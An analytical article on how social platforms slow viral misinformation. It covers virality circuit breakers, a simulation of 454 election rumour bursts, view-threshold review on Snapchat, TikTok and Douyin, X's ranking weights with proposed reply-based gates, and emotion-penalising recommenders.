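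In May 2020 Facebook said it was reducing the distribution of frequently reshared messages in Sri Lanka, where mobs had used the platform to coordinate attacks two years earlier, according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook apologizes for role in 2018 Sri Lanka unrest* (2020). It also brought WhatsApp's approach of limiting forwarding to Messenger. In *Understanding Social Media and Conflict*, Chakrabarti and Birch (2019) wrote that the company had explored a forwarding limit in Sri Lanka, adding that most users didn't want chain messages. In 2020 Facebook introduced a forwarding limit of five in Myanmar before the country's election and planned to extend it worldwide within weeks, NDTV reported.

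Demoting distant reshares is a narrower measure than removing all reshares from the feed, which researchers tested on Facebook users during the 2020 US election. Under *Posts that indicate suspicious virality*, Meta may also restrict a post whose distribution is unexpectedly high, regardless of reshare depth, until it has reviewed the post or the author has verified their identity.

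## What happens when a fast-growing post is held for review?

Meta's rule on suspicious virality is a circuit breaker. The original circuit breaker, on the New York Stock Exchange, stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls at least 7% from the previous day's close, which gives investors time to find out what has happened.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, applied the idea to social media in *Digital Fidelity and Friction*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Friction here means anything in a product's design that slows people down, and Goodman mainly wanted it to give users a chance to think. Two more detailed proposals in August 2020 put more emphasis on giving reviewers time to act. Two pandemic videos had just spread widely before reviewers acted. *Plandemic*, which claimed that masks were dangerous, got more than 8 million views in a week before the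 large platforms removed it. A video promoting the drug hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 cure got 20 million views on Facebook in 12 hours.

### Two proposals from August 2020

A circuit breaker limits the spread of a fast-growing post while it is reviewed. Its designers must decide what triggers it, how strongly it limits the post, how long it lasts, who reviews the post and what condition must be met to release it. *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* (2020), by Goodman and Karen Kornbluh, proposed blocking reshares of the fastest-growing posts. *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation* (2020), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed letting people keep sharing posts while the platform stops recommending them.

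| Part | Goodman and Kornbluh | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 100,000 interactions in 12 hours | Fast growth of a coronavirus post, especially one with known markers of misinformation |
| Strength | Nobody can reshare the post, but people can still view it | The platform stops recommending it, but people can still share it |
| Duration | Until review | Until review |
| Reviewer | Human moderators | Moderators and outside fact-checkers |
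| Release | The post breaks no policy and poses no risk to the public interest | Review is complete |

Goodman and Kornbluh chose their trigger from data on the 300 best-performing new posts from public Facebook pages within a 12-hour period. They looked for the point where the top posts begin to sharply outperform the rest, and found it at roughly the top 0.01% of such posts. The hydroxychloroquine video would have tripped the breaker within a few hours. They acknowledge that this threshold would often be too high. Romero's tweet about arsonists, with about 10,000 shares over two days, probably wouldn't have reached it. For very local rumours, they suggest separate triggers tied to a place.

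The Center for American Progress lists three signs that a fast-growing post may be misinformation. The post might resemble a claim that fact-checkers have already rejected, be trending in groups where misinformation often starts, or come from an account that repeatedly publishes misinformation. Checking for these signs as well as speed should reduce false alarms, since speed alone is a poor test of truth, but a new kind of false claim from a new account would show none of them. The think tank also suggests warning users that a post is spreading fast and hasn't been checked yet, though it worries that the label could cast doubt on true posts.

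Neither proposal sets a time limit. A trading halt ends after 15 minutes whether or not anyone understands why prices fell, whereas a held post stays held until a person reviews it. If the review takes two days, the post may have lost most of its audience even if the reviewer clears it. A platform could release posts automatically after an hour, for example, but then the false claims that take longest to check would be released before anyone had finished checking them.

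Under Goodman and Kornbluh's proposal, reviewers would decide whether to release a post by asking whether it breaks the rules or endangers the public, not whether evidence supports it. A claim with no supporting evidence could pass that review and spread at full speed again. To keep reach in line with evidence, reviewers would also need the option of releasing a post with a cap on its reach.

### Facebook's pilot

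Facebook was already testing something similar that August, according to Engadget's *Facebook is reportedly testing a ‘virality circuit breaker’ to stop misinformation*. In October, Guy Rosen, the company's vice president for integrity, described a "viral content review system" in *Preparing for Election Day* (2020) that flagged posts of any type likely to go viral on Facebook and Instagram. The company presented the system in its *October 7 2020 Press Call Transcript* (2020) as a safety net for posts that its regular review might not catch fast enough.

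A platform can flag a post for review without slowing its spread in the meantime. Facebook did slow one the following week, when it reduced the distribution of a story about Joe Biden's son Hunter while fact-checkers looked into it. Roberts calls this the first prominent use of the system. Republicans responded by warning that they would make it easier to sue the company over users' posts. A Facebook spokesperson told Roberts about one other case, an audio post suggesting that people run over protesters. The spokesperson gave no data on how often the company had used the system and did not explain why it had failed to slow four false election stories that were then circulating widely.

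Political pressure can also affect which posts reach the reviewers. Platformer's *It all comes down to this* quotes a Washington Post report that members of Facebook's policy team had suggested that a new system for escalating harmful posts should pick them evenly along ideological lines. It isn't clear whether this was the viral review system. If harmful posts aren't evenly divided, such a quota would make reviewers miss some on one side or spend time on harmless posts from the other. A trigger that only counts interactions avoids a dispute over political balance at the selection stage, although people may still have that dispute over the reviewers' decisions.

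### A simulation of 454 viral events

Because Facebook gave no results for its pilot, the best-known estimate of what a breaker could do comes from a simulation. For *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues at the University of Washington collected 1.04 billion tweets about the 2020 US election. They identified 430 incidents, each a distinct story containing false, exaggerated or misleading claims, and searched them for bursts of posting that lasted at least an hour. Their model fitted 454 of the 544 bursts they found. These contained about 10.5 million tweets, retweets, replies and quote tweets.

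The model moves forward in steps of five minutes:

expected posts in step t = exp(α + β × vₜ₋₁)

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ × δ × e^(−λt) + xₜ₋₁

xₜ₋₁ = log(total followers of everyone who posted in step t − 1)

Here v is "virality", a hidden quantity for how visible the topic is across Twitter. When people post, their followers see it, v rises, and more people post in the next five minutes. α is the baseline rate of posting, and β controls how strongly virality produces new posts. Old virality fades at a rate set by δ and λ, because people lose interest or have already seen the topic.

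The researchers estimated these parameters separately for each event. They then simulated each event 500 times from its first five minutes, drawing the new posters' follower counts from the accounts that had really posted at that time. With no intervention, the simulated events produced a median of 10.8 million posts, close to the real total.

The model simulated removal by stopping all posting at a chosen time. It simulated a circuit breaker by multiplying v by 0.9 at every step after a chosen time. It simulated a "nudge", such as a prompt to think about accuracy, by reducing every poster's follower count by a fixed percentage from the beginning.

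| Measure | Median fall in total posts | 89% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Removal after 30 minutes | 93.8% | 92.9–94.4% |
| Removal after 4 hours | 55.6% | 50.7–59.2% |
| Breaker: 10% cut in virality after 4 hours | 45.3% | 39.4–49.8% |
| 10% nudge | 26.4% | 18.1–33.5% |
| 20% nudge | 40.3% | 34.0–45.1% |
| 40% nudge | 55.6% | 50.9–59.0% |
| Ban on verified accounts after three incidents | 12.7% | 2.3–23.0% |
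| Modest combination | 53.3% | 48.2–58.2% |
| Stronger combination | 63.0% | 58.4–66.9% |

### Why the 10% cut is not a small one

In the model, four hours into an event, the breaker's 10% cut in virality prevents about 81% as many posts as removing everything does (45.3 ÷ 55.6). Because virality isn't a count of views, this doesn't show that platforms could get most of the benefit of removal by showing posts to 10% fewer people.

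Virality sits inside an exponent. Suppose that β × v is 5 when the breaker trips. A 10% cut lowers it to 4.5, and since α stays the same, expected posts in the next step fall by

1 − e^(4.5 − 5) = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

The cut also repeats every five minutes. Suppose that 80% of virality carries over from one step to the next, and that new posts add 1 to β × v each time. Without a breaker it would stay at 5, because 5 × 0.8 + 1 = 5. With the breaker, if each reduced value carries over, it goes

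- from 5 to 4.5
- then to (4.5 × 0.8 + 1) × 0.9 = 4.14
- then to (4.14 × 0.8 + 1) × 0.9 ≈ 3.88

Expected posts are now 67% lower than they would have been, and 83% lower after an hour. This slightly understates the reduction, because fewer people posting would also mean that new posts add less than 1.

The logarithm makes the difference larger still. If the people posting in one step have a million followers between them, they add log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 to virality. Cutting that contribution by 10% leaves about 12.4, the logarithm of roughly 250,000, so the cut is equivalent to losing three-quarters of the followers.

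Of the simulations, the 10% nudge most resembles showing posts to 10% fewer people. It lowered total posts by 26.4%, even though it applied from the start of every event. To match the breaker's 45.3% reduction, a platform would need to cut reach by much more than 10%.

### When the breaker catches few events

The removal and breaker figures in the table also assume that the platform catches every event. If it catches only 20% of them, and those are typical in size, the breaker's overall effect falls to about 9% (0.2 × 45.3%), and the effect of removal after 30 minutes falls to about 19%. Catching the largest events instead would prevent more posts.

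The modest combination applies the breaker to only 5% of events after two hours and removes a fifth of those after four hours. It also applies a 10% nudge to everyone, bans accounts that Twitter had since removed, and bans verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers after three incidents. By the same reasoning, the breaker and removals together could have prevented at most about 5% of posts, so nearly all of the 53.3% must come from the nudge and the bans. The stronger version doubles the share of events caught, the virality cut and the nudge. It also halves the response times and lowers the follower threshold to 50,000.

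Nobody has tested these results on a real platform. The researchers dropped the events that their model fitted badly, along with the claims about Dominion voting machines, which people discussed heavily for long periods. The model is also likely to fail when news coverage drives the posting. Only 40% of an incident's posts came during its largest event, and the simulations provide little direct evidence about the quieter periods. Users might also get around a real breaker by posting screenshots or links to other sites.

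### The cost of false alarms

All 454 events involved false or misleading claims, so the simulation leaves out what a breaker would do to everything else.

Suppose that 10,000 posts trip the breaker in one day and 5% of them are false. The breaker holds 500 false posts and 9,500 others. Suppose also that review takes two hours, that each post would have gained 20,000 views in that time, and that the breaker halves this number. It then prevents 5 million views of false posts and holds back 95 million views of other posts, or 19 for each view of a false post.

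Losing most of those 95 million views does little harm, because a joke or a clip of a goal can wait two hours and many people will still see it later. But if 1% of the 9,500 posts contain something urgent, such as an evacuation route, 950,000 of the views held back are of urgent posts. Whether the breaker is worth using depends on how much harm a missed warning does compared with a false claim, which will differ between a wildfire and a celebrity rumour.

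Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 80% of the false posts and wrongly restrict 2% of the others, they keep limits on 400 false posts and 190 others, so nearly a third of the restricted posts shouldn't be. An appeal may not fix this. In Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*, the British fact-checking charity describes how TikTok penalised one of its own videos, which was about misinformation, and then rejected its appeal without a meaningful explanation. (That case didn't necessarily involve a popularity trigger.)

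A platform can hold back fewer views of other material by reviewing faster. If views arrive at a steady rate, shortening the hold to 15 minutes would reduce the number held back from 95 million to about 12 million. But faster review requires enough staff, and at ten minutes per post, 10,000 reviews would occupy about 210 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers can recognise a joke in less than ten minutes but often need longer to check a claim, so it would make sense to sort the posts quickly, release the obviously harmless ones, and spend the remaining time on the rest.

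Better triggers also reduce the number of other posts the breaker holds for each false one. If markers like those the Center for American Progress proposes raised the share of held posts that are false from 5% to 20%, that number would fall from 19 to four.

### Breaking news and trusted sources

Breaking news is the hardest case. Suppose a resident posts a video of a fire crossing a road, and it spreads quickly because people nearby need it. A reviewer can look for older copies of the footage or compare the landscape with a map, but the video may get half of its first-day views before the reviewer finishes.

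The two 2020 designs would treat this video differently. If the platform only stops recommending it, the resident's followers still see it and can pass it on to neighbours. If the platform blocks resharing, they can pass it on only by taking a screenshot or posting it again. Only stopping recommendations seems better for emergencies, but it would also let rumours circulate locally, and in Oregon the false reports did much of their damage near the fires.

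Exempting trusted sources would let established news organisations report without delay and save reviewers some work. It wouldn't help the resident, who has no record of accuracy, until a newsroom picked up the video.

An exemption for prominent people would be much riskier. The Center for American Progress cites a Reuters Institute analysis of coronavirus misinformation which found that politicians, celebrities and other public figures made 20% of the false or misleading claims but drew 69% of the engagement. A circuit breaker that skipped their accounts would miss the claims that drew most of the engagement. Official sources can also be wrong. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at first recommended against masks and later reversed its advice.

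A platform could review decisions about trusted accounts more carefully rather than exempt those accounts. TikTok applies additional quality checks to moderation decisions about some accounts. A similar rule could require a second reviewer before the platform holds a news organisation's post. This would reduce mistaken holds while still letting the platform stop a post that contains a serious error.

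### Platforms that review posts as views rise

Snapchat, TikTok and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) all review some posts again as they become popular. These reviews depend mostly on the number of views, so they can also catch a post that grows slowly.

Snapchat's rule is the closest to a hold. On Spotlight, its public video feed, automated systems check each video before recommending it and keep reassessing it afterwards. According to a page that Snap updated in September 2026, human moderators review a video once it has "a certain number of views", before it can reach a large audience. Its reach therefore stays limited until a moderator approves it.

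TikTok's rule is looser. Its automated systems "may send" videos with many views to human moderators, according to the company's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025. TikTok doesn't specify the number of views or whether it slows the video's spread during the review. Andrew Kaung, a former TikTok employee, has said the threshold was at one point 10,000 views. TikTok also reports that it uses language models to pick out specific claims from videos so moderators can assess them faster, which could shorten the wait.

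Douyin reviews posts in three stages, and those with more traffic go through more assessments and face stricter standards, according to a ganhuoku.cn (2025) account of a website about the app's recommendations and moderation. Douyin's parent company, ByteDance, launched the website. In *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*, Feng links it to public concern about the algorithm. Some of Douyin's reviewers are volunteers. The reporter in Caixin's *How Millions of Douyin Users Decide What Stays and What Disappears* (2025) became one after an identity check and a multiple-choice test on the platform's policies. Someone who passes such a test may know the rules and still be unable to tell whether a news report is true.

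Douyin has a separate process for checking facts about trending events by contacting local authorities and news organisations. It also blocks some posts before reviewing them, but only when a business reports a clear violation of its rights. Huanqiu's *抖音发布2024治理报告* (2025), a Chinese news summary of Douyin's annual report, gives an average of 16.9 hours for handling businesses' complaints, down from 46.9. A hold that long would last past the point when a typical post has reached most of its audience.

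The figures these companies give don't show whether reviewing popular posts works. TikTok reports that in 2024 over 96% of the content its automated systems removed had no views at the time. That figure describes the check before publication and leaves out any harmful videos the systems missed, which a popularity review is supposed to find. Douyin reports acting on 4.52 million rumours in 2024, but not how many people had already seen them. To judge these reviews, outsiders would need to know how many posts triggered one, how long the posts waited and how many the reviewers cleared.

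Review at a threshold also comes too late for people who have already watched the video. Douyin said it planned in 2025 to start recommending corrections to users who had seen a rumour before the platform removed it.

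## Can the scoring formula withhold reach until a post earns it?

A platform can also limit a post before anyone has seen it, because its ranking system predicts how people will react and a gate can use those predictions to hold down the post's score. Li and Gao propose a gate for X that would hold back a post unless the model predicts that enough people will reply to it or quote it. This doesn't require reviewers or a decision about whether the claim is true, but it only makes sense if replies and quotes are a sign of quality.

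### The weights behind X's score

In 2023, X's weighted sum used weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. PostEverywhere, a social media software company, also lists weights of 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with and −369 for a report.

The weights multiply the chance that one viewer will react, not the number of past reactions. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to affect the score. In August 2026 that weight was −234, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code. At that weight, a 0.1% chance of a report lowers the score by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it.

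X changes these weights fairly often. Twitter replaced the first set it published in 2023, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that the January 2026 release left the weights out. When X published them again in August 2026, a reply's weight had fallen from 27 times that of a like to ten times. A reply and a quote each counted 5.0, while a like still counted 0.5. Copying a post's link counted about 20, according to Social Media Today. By December a like had risen to 0.708, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's summary of the latest code.

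X also adjusts scores after adding them up. For example, it multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, and does the same to replies and retweets from accounts the viewer does follow. A gate could be one more multiplier at this stage, which X could add without retraining its model.

### How likes make up for missing replies

In a weighted sum, one reaction can make up for another at a fixed ratio. With the 2023 weights, a post's score falls by 0.135 if its reply probability drops by one percentage point. The post can recover this with 13.5 more percentage points of retweet probability or 27 more of like probability.

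Here are two posts with very different predictions. The 2023 list had no weight for quotes, so the example uses the weight of 2.0 that Li and Gao assumed.

| Reaction | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Quote | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Post A scores 0.675 + 0.04 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.515, and post B scores 1.215 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.515. The scores are equal, although replies and quotes make up about 32% of the reactions expected for post B and about 6% of those expected for post A.

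Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility. They prove that any rule with fixed exchange rates puts posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so changing the weights can't remove it. Removing it requires an exchange rate that depends on the predictions, so that likes count for less when predicted replies are low.

Li and Gao favour replies and quotes because psychology distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. A like or retweet takes one tap, while a reply or quote has to be written. They also found in real data that, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up a smaller share of all replies, retweets and quotes when the post linked to a low-credibility site (33.0%) than when it linked to a high-credibility one (46.4%).

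### Three formulas for a gate

Li and Gao split the sum into a slow part (replies and quotes) and a fast part (retweets and likes), keeping the same weights. For post A, slow is 0.715 and fast is 0.8. For post B, slow is 1.315 and fast is 0.2. They then tested three ways of combining the parts:

- Multiplicative gate: slow × (1 + α × fast)
- Ratio correction: (slow + fast) ÷ (1 + α × fast ÷ (slow + ε))
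- Threshold gate: (slow + fast) × σ((slow − θ) ÷ scale)

In the multiplicative gate, likes and retweets can only amplify an existing slow part, so a post whose slow part is zero scores zero. The ratio correction lowers the score of posts whose fast part is large compared with their slow part. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

The threshold gate uses the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It halves the score of a post whose slow part exactly equals the threshold θ, and the scale sets how sharply the gate opens around that point. With θ at 1 and the scale at 0.5, the two posts score

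A: 1.515 × σ(−0.57) ≈ 1.515 × 0.361 ≈ 0.55

B: 1.515 × σ(0.63) ≈ 1.515 × 0.652 ≈ 0.99

| Rule | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.515 | 1.515 |
| Multiplicative gate (α = 1) | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| Ratio correction (α = 1) | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| Threshold gate (θ = 1, scale = 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.99 |

Post B loses about a third of its score even though it clears the threshold. This doesn't hurt B, because ranking depends on relative scores and B now scores well above A.

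### A test on election posts

Li and Gao built a simulation from 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election. They labelled a post low-credibility if all its rated links went to sites on Iffy+, a combined list of unreliable publishers, and high-credibility if they all went to mainstream outlets on a list the researchers compiled. Only about 2.2% of posts got either label.

The researchers trained a small version of X's ranking model to predict the four reactions from 18 features of the author, the post and the time of day. They then gave 2,500 posts with each label simulated exposure in proportion to their scores. A post with the median score got about 101 exposures. As a check, they compared the simulated exposure of 18,884 labelled posts with the views X had recorded. The low-credibility posts had 22.1% of the simulated exposure and 20.6% of the real views.

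Every rule was run 100 times to allow for chance in how people react. Exposure was the same in each run because the score determines it.

The main outcome is the credibility gap, the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts. A negative change means exposure moved away from low-credibility posts.

| Rule | Change in the gap (exposures per post) |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with the reply weight halved | +1.5 |
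| Ratio correction | −2.6 |
| Multiplicative gate | −16.1 |
| Threshold gate | −37.8 |

Li and Gao call a negative change "narrowing" the gap, which is confusing. Low-credibility posts already trailed high-credibility ones, averaging only a third as many views in the real data, and the gates put them further behind.

The direction of the result was the same in all 46 variations that Li and Gao tried, including different ranking models and different ways of sorting reactions into fast and slow. It was also the same at all 23 settings of the gates.

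Li and Gao also tested 2,083 sets of weights to see whether changing the weights in the sum could match the threshold gate's effect. Of these, 74.3% widened the gap, meaning they moved exposure toward low-credibility posts. Only 1.0% achieved at least half of the gate's effect. The best set achieved 74.6% of it, but gave all the weight to quotes. X's August 2026 weights made no clear difference to the gap and barely changed the order of posts.

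Among the other sets whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the 2023 ranking, the best achieved 64.0% of the gate's effect. This counts against Li and Gao's argument that a platform couldn't adopt the effective sets because they would change the ranking too much. If the platform required a correlation of at least 0.95, the best set would achieve 24.3% of the gate's effect.

### Why the effect is smaller than it looks

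The gap can grow without any post changing its place in the ranking. Suppose the median score is 1, every low-credibility post scores 0.9 and every high-credibility post scores 1.1. Squaring all the scores keeps the order the same but changes the two groups' scores to 0.81 and 1.21, which doubles the gap from −0.2 to −0.4. A rule can therefore look effective just because it spreads scores out. The threshold gate does this by lowering weak posts' scores more than strong ones', and Li and Gao acknowledge that this inflates the results at high thresholds.

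Their placebo test used a similar gate that required predicted likes and retweets instead of replies and quotes. It moved the gap by 12.1 less than the real gate, which implies a change of about −25.7. Around two-thirds of the effect therefore appears even when the gate uses likes and retweets. The placebo moved different posts down, so the choice of reactions still matters, but it accounts for only about a third of the real gate's −37.8 change.

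The ratio correction is also effectively a re-weighting. When α is 1 and ε is negligible, as in the table above, its formula simplifies to the slow part alone, which is the same as setting the weights for likes and retweets to zero. Li and Gao tested zero weights separately and found that they achieved 6.9% of the threshold gate's effect. The ratio correction achieves about 7% (2.6 ÷ 37.8). So only the other two formulas show the advantage of gates over weights.

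A fairer measure is each group's share of a fixed amount of exposure. The table shows changes relative to the weighted sum.

| Threshold | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-credibility share | −2.9% | −5.0% | −7.0% | −8.1% |
| High-credibility share | +2.3% | +3.9% | +5.5% | +6.4% |
| Predicted engagement per exposure | +9.4% | +17.4% | +27.2% | +37.4% |
| Top fifth of posts that stay there | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.6% |

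The two shares add up to 100%, so these figures imply that low-credibility posts started with about 44% of the exposure. A threshold of 2 would reduce that modestly, to about 40.5%.

The last row raises a bigger doubt. Li and Gao present the stable top of the ranking as good for platforms, because the most engaging posts stay where they are. But X picks 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35, so if the gate mostly reorders the middle of the ranking, many users might not notice. The simulation gives every post some exposure in proportion to its score, whereas in a real feed a post in the middle of the list often gets none. The simulation also gives each post the same score for every viewer, and the effect could be larger when each viewer has a different set of candidates.

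The predicted rise in engagement is the weakest result. The same model sets the scores and estimates how much people will react, so a rule that favours posts with high predictions will almost always produce a predicted gain. Only an experiment with real users could show whether they would react more.

In the simulation, a retweet doesn't bring in new viewers, so small cuts can't compound as they do in the branching model. The simulation may therefore understate the gate's effect. But compounding would only help if the cuts fell on posts with an R close to 1, and the gate mostly leaves the highest-scoring posts alone.

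Outside researchers may soon be able to run a better test than one that relies entirely on an 18-feature imitation. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that X's August 2026 release includes a ranker that people can run themselves.

### What replies measure

A reply shows that someone chose to respond, which isn't evidence for the post's claim. To check whether their gate lowers misleading claims, Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 of the labelled posts, without giving it the ratings of the sites the posts linked to. The gate lowered the misleading posts slightly less than the others.

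The result was the same when Li and Gao compared the 851 posts in their data that had at least one Community Note with similar posts that had none. Nearly all the notes called the post misleading. The posts with notes relied less on likes and retweets, so the gate would again lower them slightly less. A likely reason is that people reply to dubious claims to dispute them.

Anger also produces replies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users through a browser extension and asked them about their values for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. Epstein thinks this is partly because the algorithm weights replies heavily, even though they are less than 7% of interactions on X.

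Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the model's reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in people's feeds. (The post appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.) X had responded by raising the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 when the viewer and the author follow each other, so that conversations between friends count for more than arguments with strangers. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. That is the company's own account, and Engadget's writer hadn't noticed an improvement.

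This counts against Li and Gao's gate, which would make reach depend even more on the prediction that X blames for ragebait. Counting only replies between mutual followers might reduce ragebait, but it would do less to limit rumours, which friends also discuss.

A gate on replies would also favour prominent people. Li and Gao compared how many replies posts drew, relative to retweets and likes, in the top and bottom fifth of various features. Posts from accounts with many followers or paid verification drew relatively more replies. Both differences were about twice as large as the one for links to low-credibility sites. In their simulation, the threshold gate more than halved the scores of 63.4% of low-credibility posts, but also those of 47.3% of high-credibility posts.

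A resident might post a video of a fire crossing a road. If the account has few followers and neighbours are more likely to share the video than discuss it, its predictions would probably look like post A's, and the resident couldn't do much about that either. In Li and Gao's version, the predictions depend only on the author, the post and the time, so the gate never opens further however people react. X's real model does take account of reactions as they come in, which would give a post some chance to earn its reach, but through replies rather than evidence such as a second witness or a statement from the fire service.

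About 97% of the posts in the data have no credibility label, so nobody knows whether the gate treats them sensibly. When Li and Gao mixed 5,000 unlabelled posts with 5,000 labelled ones, the unlabelled posts moved up slightly on average. They made up half of the mixture but only 18% of the 10% of posts that fell furthest. This suggests the gate wouldn't push most ordinary posts far down the ranking, but the test doesn't show how many of the posts that moved up were misleading.

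### Adding a signal about the claim

Li and Gao tried to fix the problem with claims by adding a second gate. They trained a simple text classifier on the 400 rated posts to estimate how likely a post was to be misleading, and multiplied the threshold gate's score by

g^η

Here g falls from 1 toward 0 as the classifier rates a post more suspicious, and η sets how strongly g affects the post's score. A post with g = 0.5 loses half its score at η = 1 but only about 10% at η = 0.15.

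With η at 1, misleading posts fell further than others, but the posts that relied most on likes and retweets no longer did. With η at 0.15, the combined rule achieved both aims, as misleading posts fell significantly further than others and the posts that relied most on likes and retweets fell almost as far as before.

The classifier learned from only 400 examples, all about one election and all rated by a language model, so it may have learned to recognize the style of those posts rather than whether their claims are true. The formula's structure is more promising. A platform could keep it but replace g with a direct measure of how much evidence a claim has, such as independent reports or a confirmed fact-check. The gate would then hold a post back for lack of evidence, as it should, and its accuracy would depend on that measure.

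### People would adapt

The simulation assumes that authors and users behave as they did in 2024, but if X introduced the gate, authors would ask more questions, pick more fights and beg for comments. Li and Gao expect replies to be harder to fake than likes because writing takes effort, but with language models it now takes very little.

X's code already shows signs of this contest. According to Mick, it includes a check for AI-written replies under large accounts, and in November 2026 X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A post with the reply label is supposed to get no points for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is probably active but couldn't confirm it from the public code.

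Mick also found a rule that X has built but not switched on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post got more than seven retweets for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. Like Li and Gao's idea, it penalises a post for its mix of reactions. It differs in using reactions that have already happened and in treating retweets as a worse sign than likes, whereas Li and Gao put both in the fast group.

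### Facebook stops rewarding onward shares

Facebook made a simpler change to its formula in spring 2020. Its ranking system predicted whether a user would reshare a post and how much further the post would spread after that, and it ranked posts higher if it expected them to keep spreading. Facebook stopped using the second prediction for civic and health posts, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. According to the newspaper, early tests had reduced the spread of false content, but it didn't report by how much.

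The branching model shows why this could matter a lot. Take the post from the worked example, with 100 views per share and an R of 1.5, which gets about 17,100 views in ten rounds. If a bonus for expected resharing gave it 20% more views per share, R would be 1.8 and the total would be

(1.8¹¹ − 1) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 802 shares, and 802 × 120 ≈ 96,000 views

Removing the bonus would prevent more than 80% of those views. The bonus goes to posts that already spread easily, so removing it would mainly affect those posts, whether they are true or false.

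In Li and Gao's terms, Facebook changed the weights rather than adding a gate. Li and Gao found that new weights achieve little, but this doesn't show whether Facebook's change worked. Facebook removed a prediction of what later viewers would do, while Li and Gao's model predicts only what the immediate viewer will do.

The change didn't stop every rumour, as it was already in place when the Oregon arson rumours spread on Facebook that September. Facebook hasn't said whether its system classed those posts as civic. Any rule that applies only to certain topics depends on such classification, which is a weakness. Facebook's plans for the *Big Levers* experiment included a similar change.

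### Feedback control

All of these rules require the platform to choose a fixed setting, such as the threshold θ. Control engineers usually prefer a system that measures the results of its actions and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. *Learning to Control Misinformation* (Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale, 2025) applies this approach to a recommender.

In their model, each user has an emotional state between 0 (neutral or positive) and 1 (highly emotional), and the recommender shows everyone content with an intensity of u. Users' emotions move toward those of their contacts and toward the content they see, although some users stay closer to where they began. The recommender then looks at the new states and chooses the next u to make this total as small as possible:

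sum over users of (user's state − u)² + ρ × number of users × u²

The first part keeps the content close to users' current mood, which the model treats as engagement. The second part is a penalty for emotional content. The best choice is

u = average state ÷ (1 + ρ)

In the larger test network, users start with an average state of about 0.78. With no penalty, the recommender would therefore show content at 0.78, and with ρ at 2.5 it would show content at 0.22. That content makes users calmer, so the next recommendation is calmer too.

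Pagan and colleagues tested this with 2,000 true and 2,000 false statements from a fact-checking dataset. A language model scored how emotional each statement was, and false ones averaged 0.54 and true ones 0.38. In a network of 100 simulated users, the penalty reduced the share of false statements among those recommended by up to 76%. In a network of six users, one of them a stubborn extremist, the reduction was about 70%.

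These numbers depend almost entirely on false statements being more emotional than true ones. The recommender picks calm statements, which are mostly true in this dataset, without checking any claims. When Pagan and colleagues raised ρ above 3, the results got slightly worse, probably because the calmest statements included some false ones in neutral language. On a real platform, people who write false claims could learn to sound calm, while someone reporting a fire would probably still sound alarmed.

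The penalty also reduced engagement in the simulation. In the larger network, the distance between users' moods and the content grew as the penalty increased, though it levelled off at around ρ = 3. In the six-user network, the median distance hardly changed, and the extremist accounted for most of the lost engagement.

The original formula gives new content an extra penalty that fades as the content ages. Pagan and colleagues set the rate of fading to zero in their simulations, so every item got the full penalty regardless of age. The fading penalty, which is the part of the design that most resembles waiting for evidence, is therefore untested.

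They also kept ρ constant within each run, and suggest that future versions could raise it automatically when misinformation surges, for instance during an election. That would let a platform leave most posts alone in quiet periods. But an automatic controller would need to know how much misinformation is currently circulating. Community Notes usually arrive many hours after the post, so a controller that relied on them would be responding to earlier rumours.

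## Do diversity requirements slow unsupported posts?

A platform can apply a diversity requirement without estimating how much misinformation is circulating. It only has to tell sources, authors or viewpoints apart. But the term covers three rules, and only two of them limit how far a post can spread.

| Where the rule requires variety | Example | Effect on reach |
|---|---|---|
| Within one user's feed | At most two posts about the same story | Rearranges posts |
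| Among the people who support a post | Likes must come from both political sides | Limits posts that only one side likes |
| Among the sources that confirm a claim | Two newsrooms must confirm it independently | Limits posts until the confirmations arrive |

Tech Policy Press' *What is media diversity and do recommender systems have it* similarly distinguishes what each user sees from which users each producer reaches. A feed has limited space, so moving a post down in one feed makes room there for another post. A rule about a post's supporters or sources applies to the post itself, so it can limit its reach in every feed.

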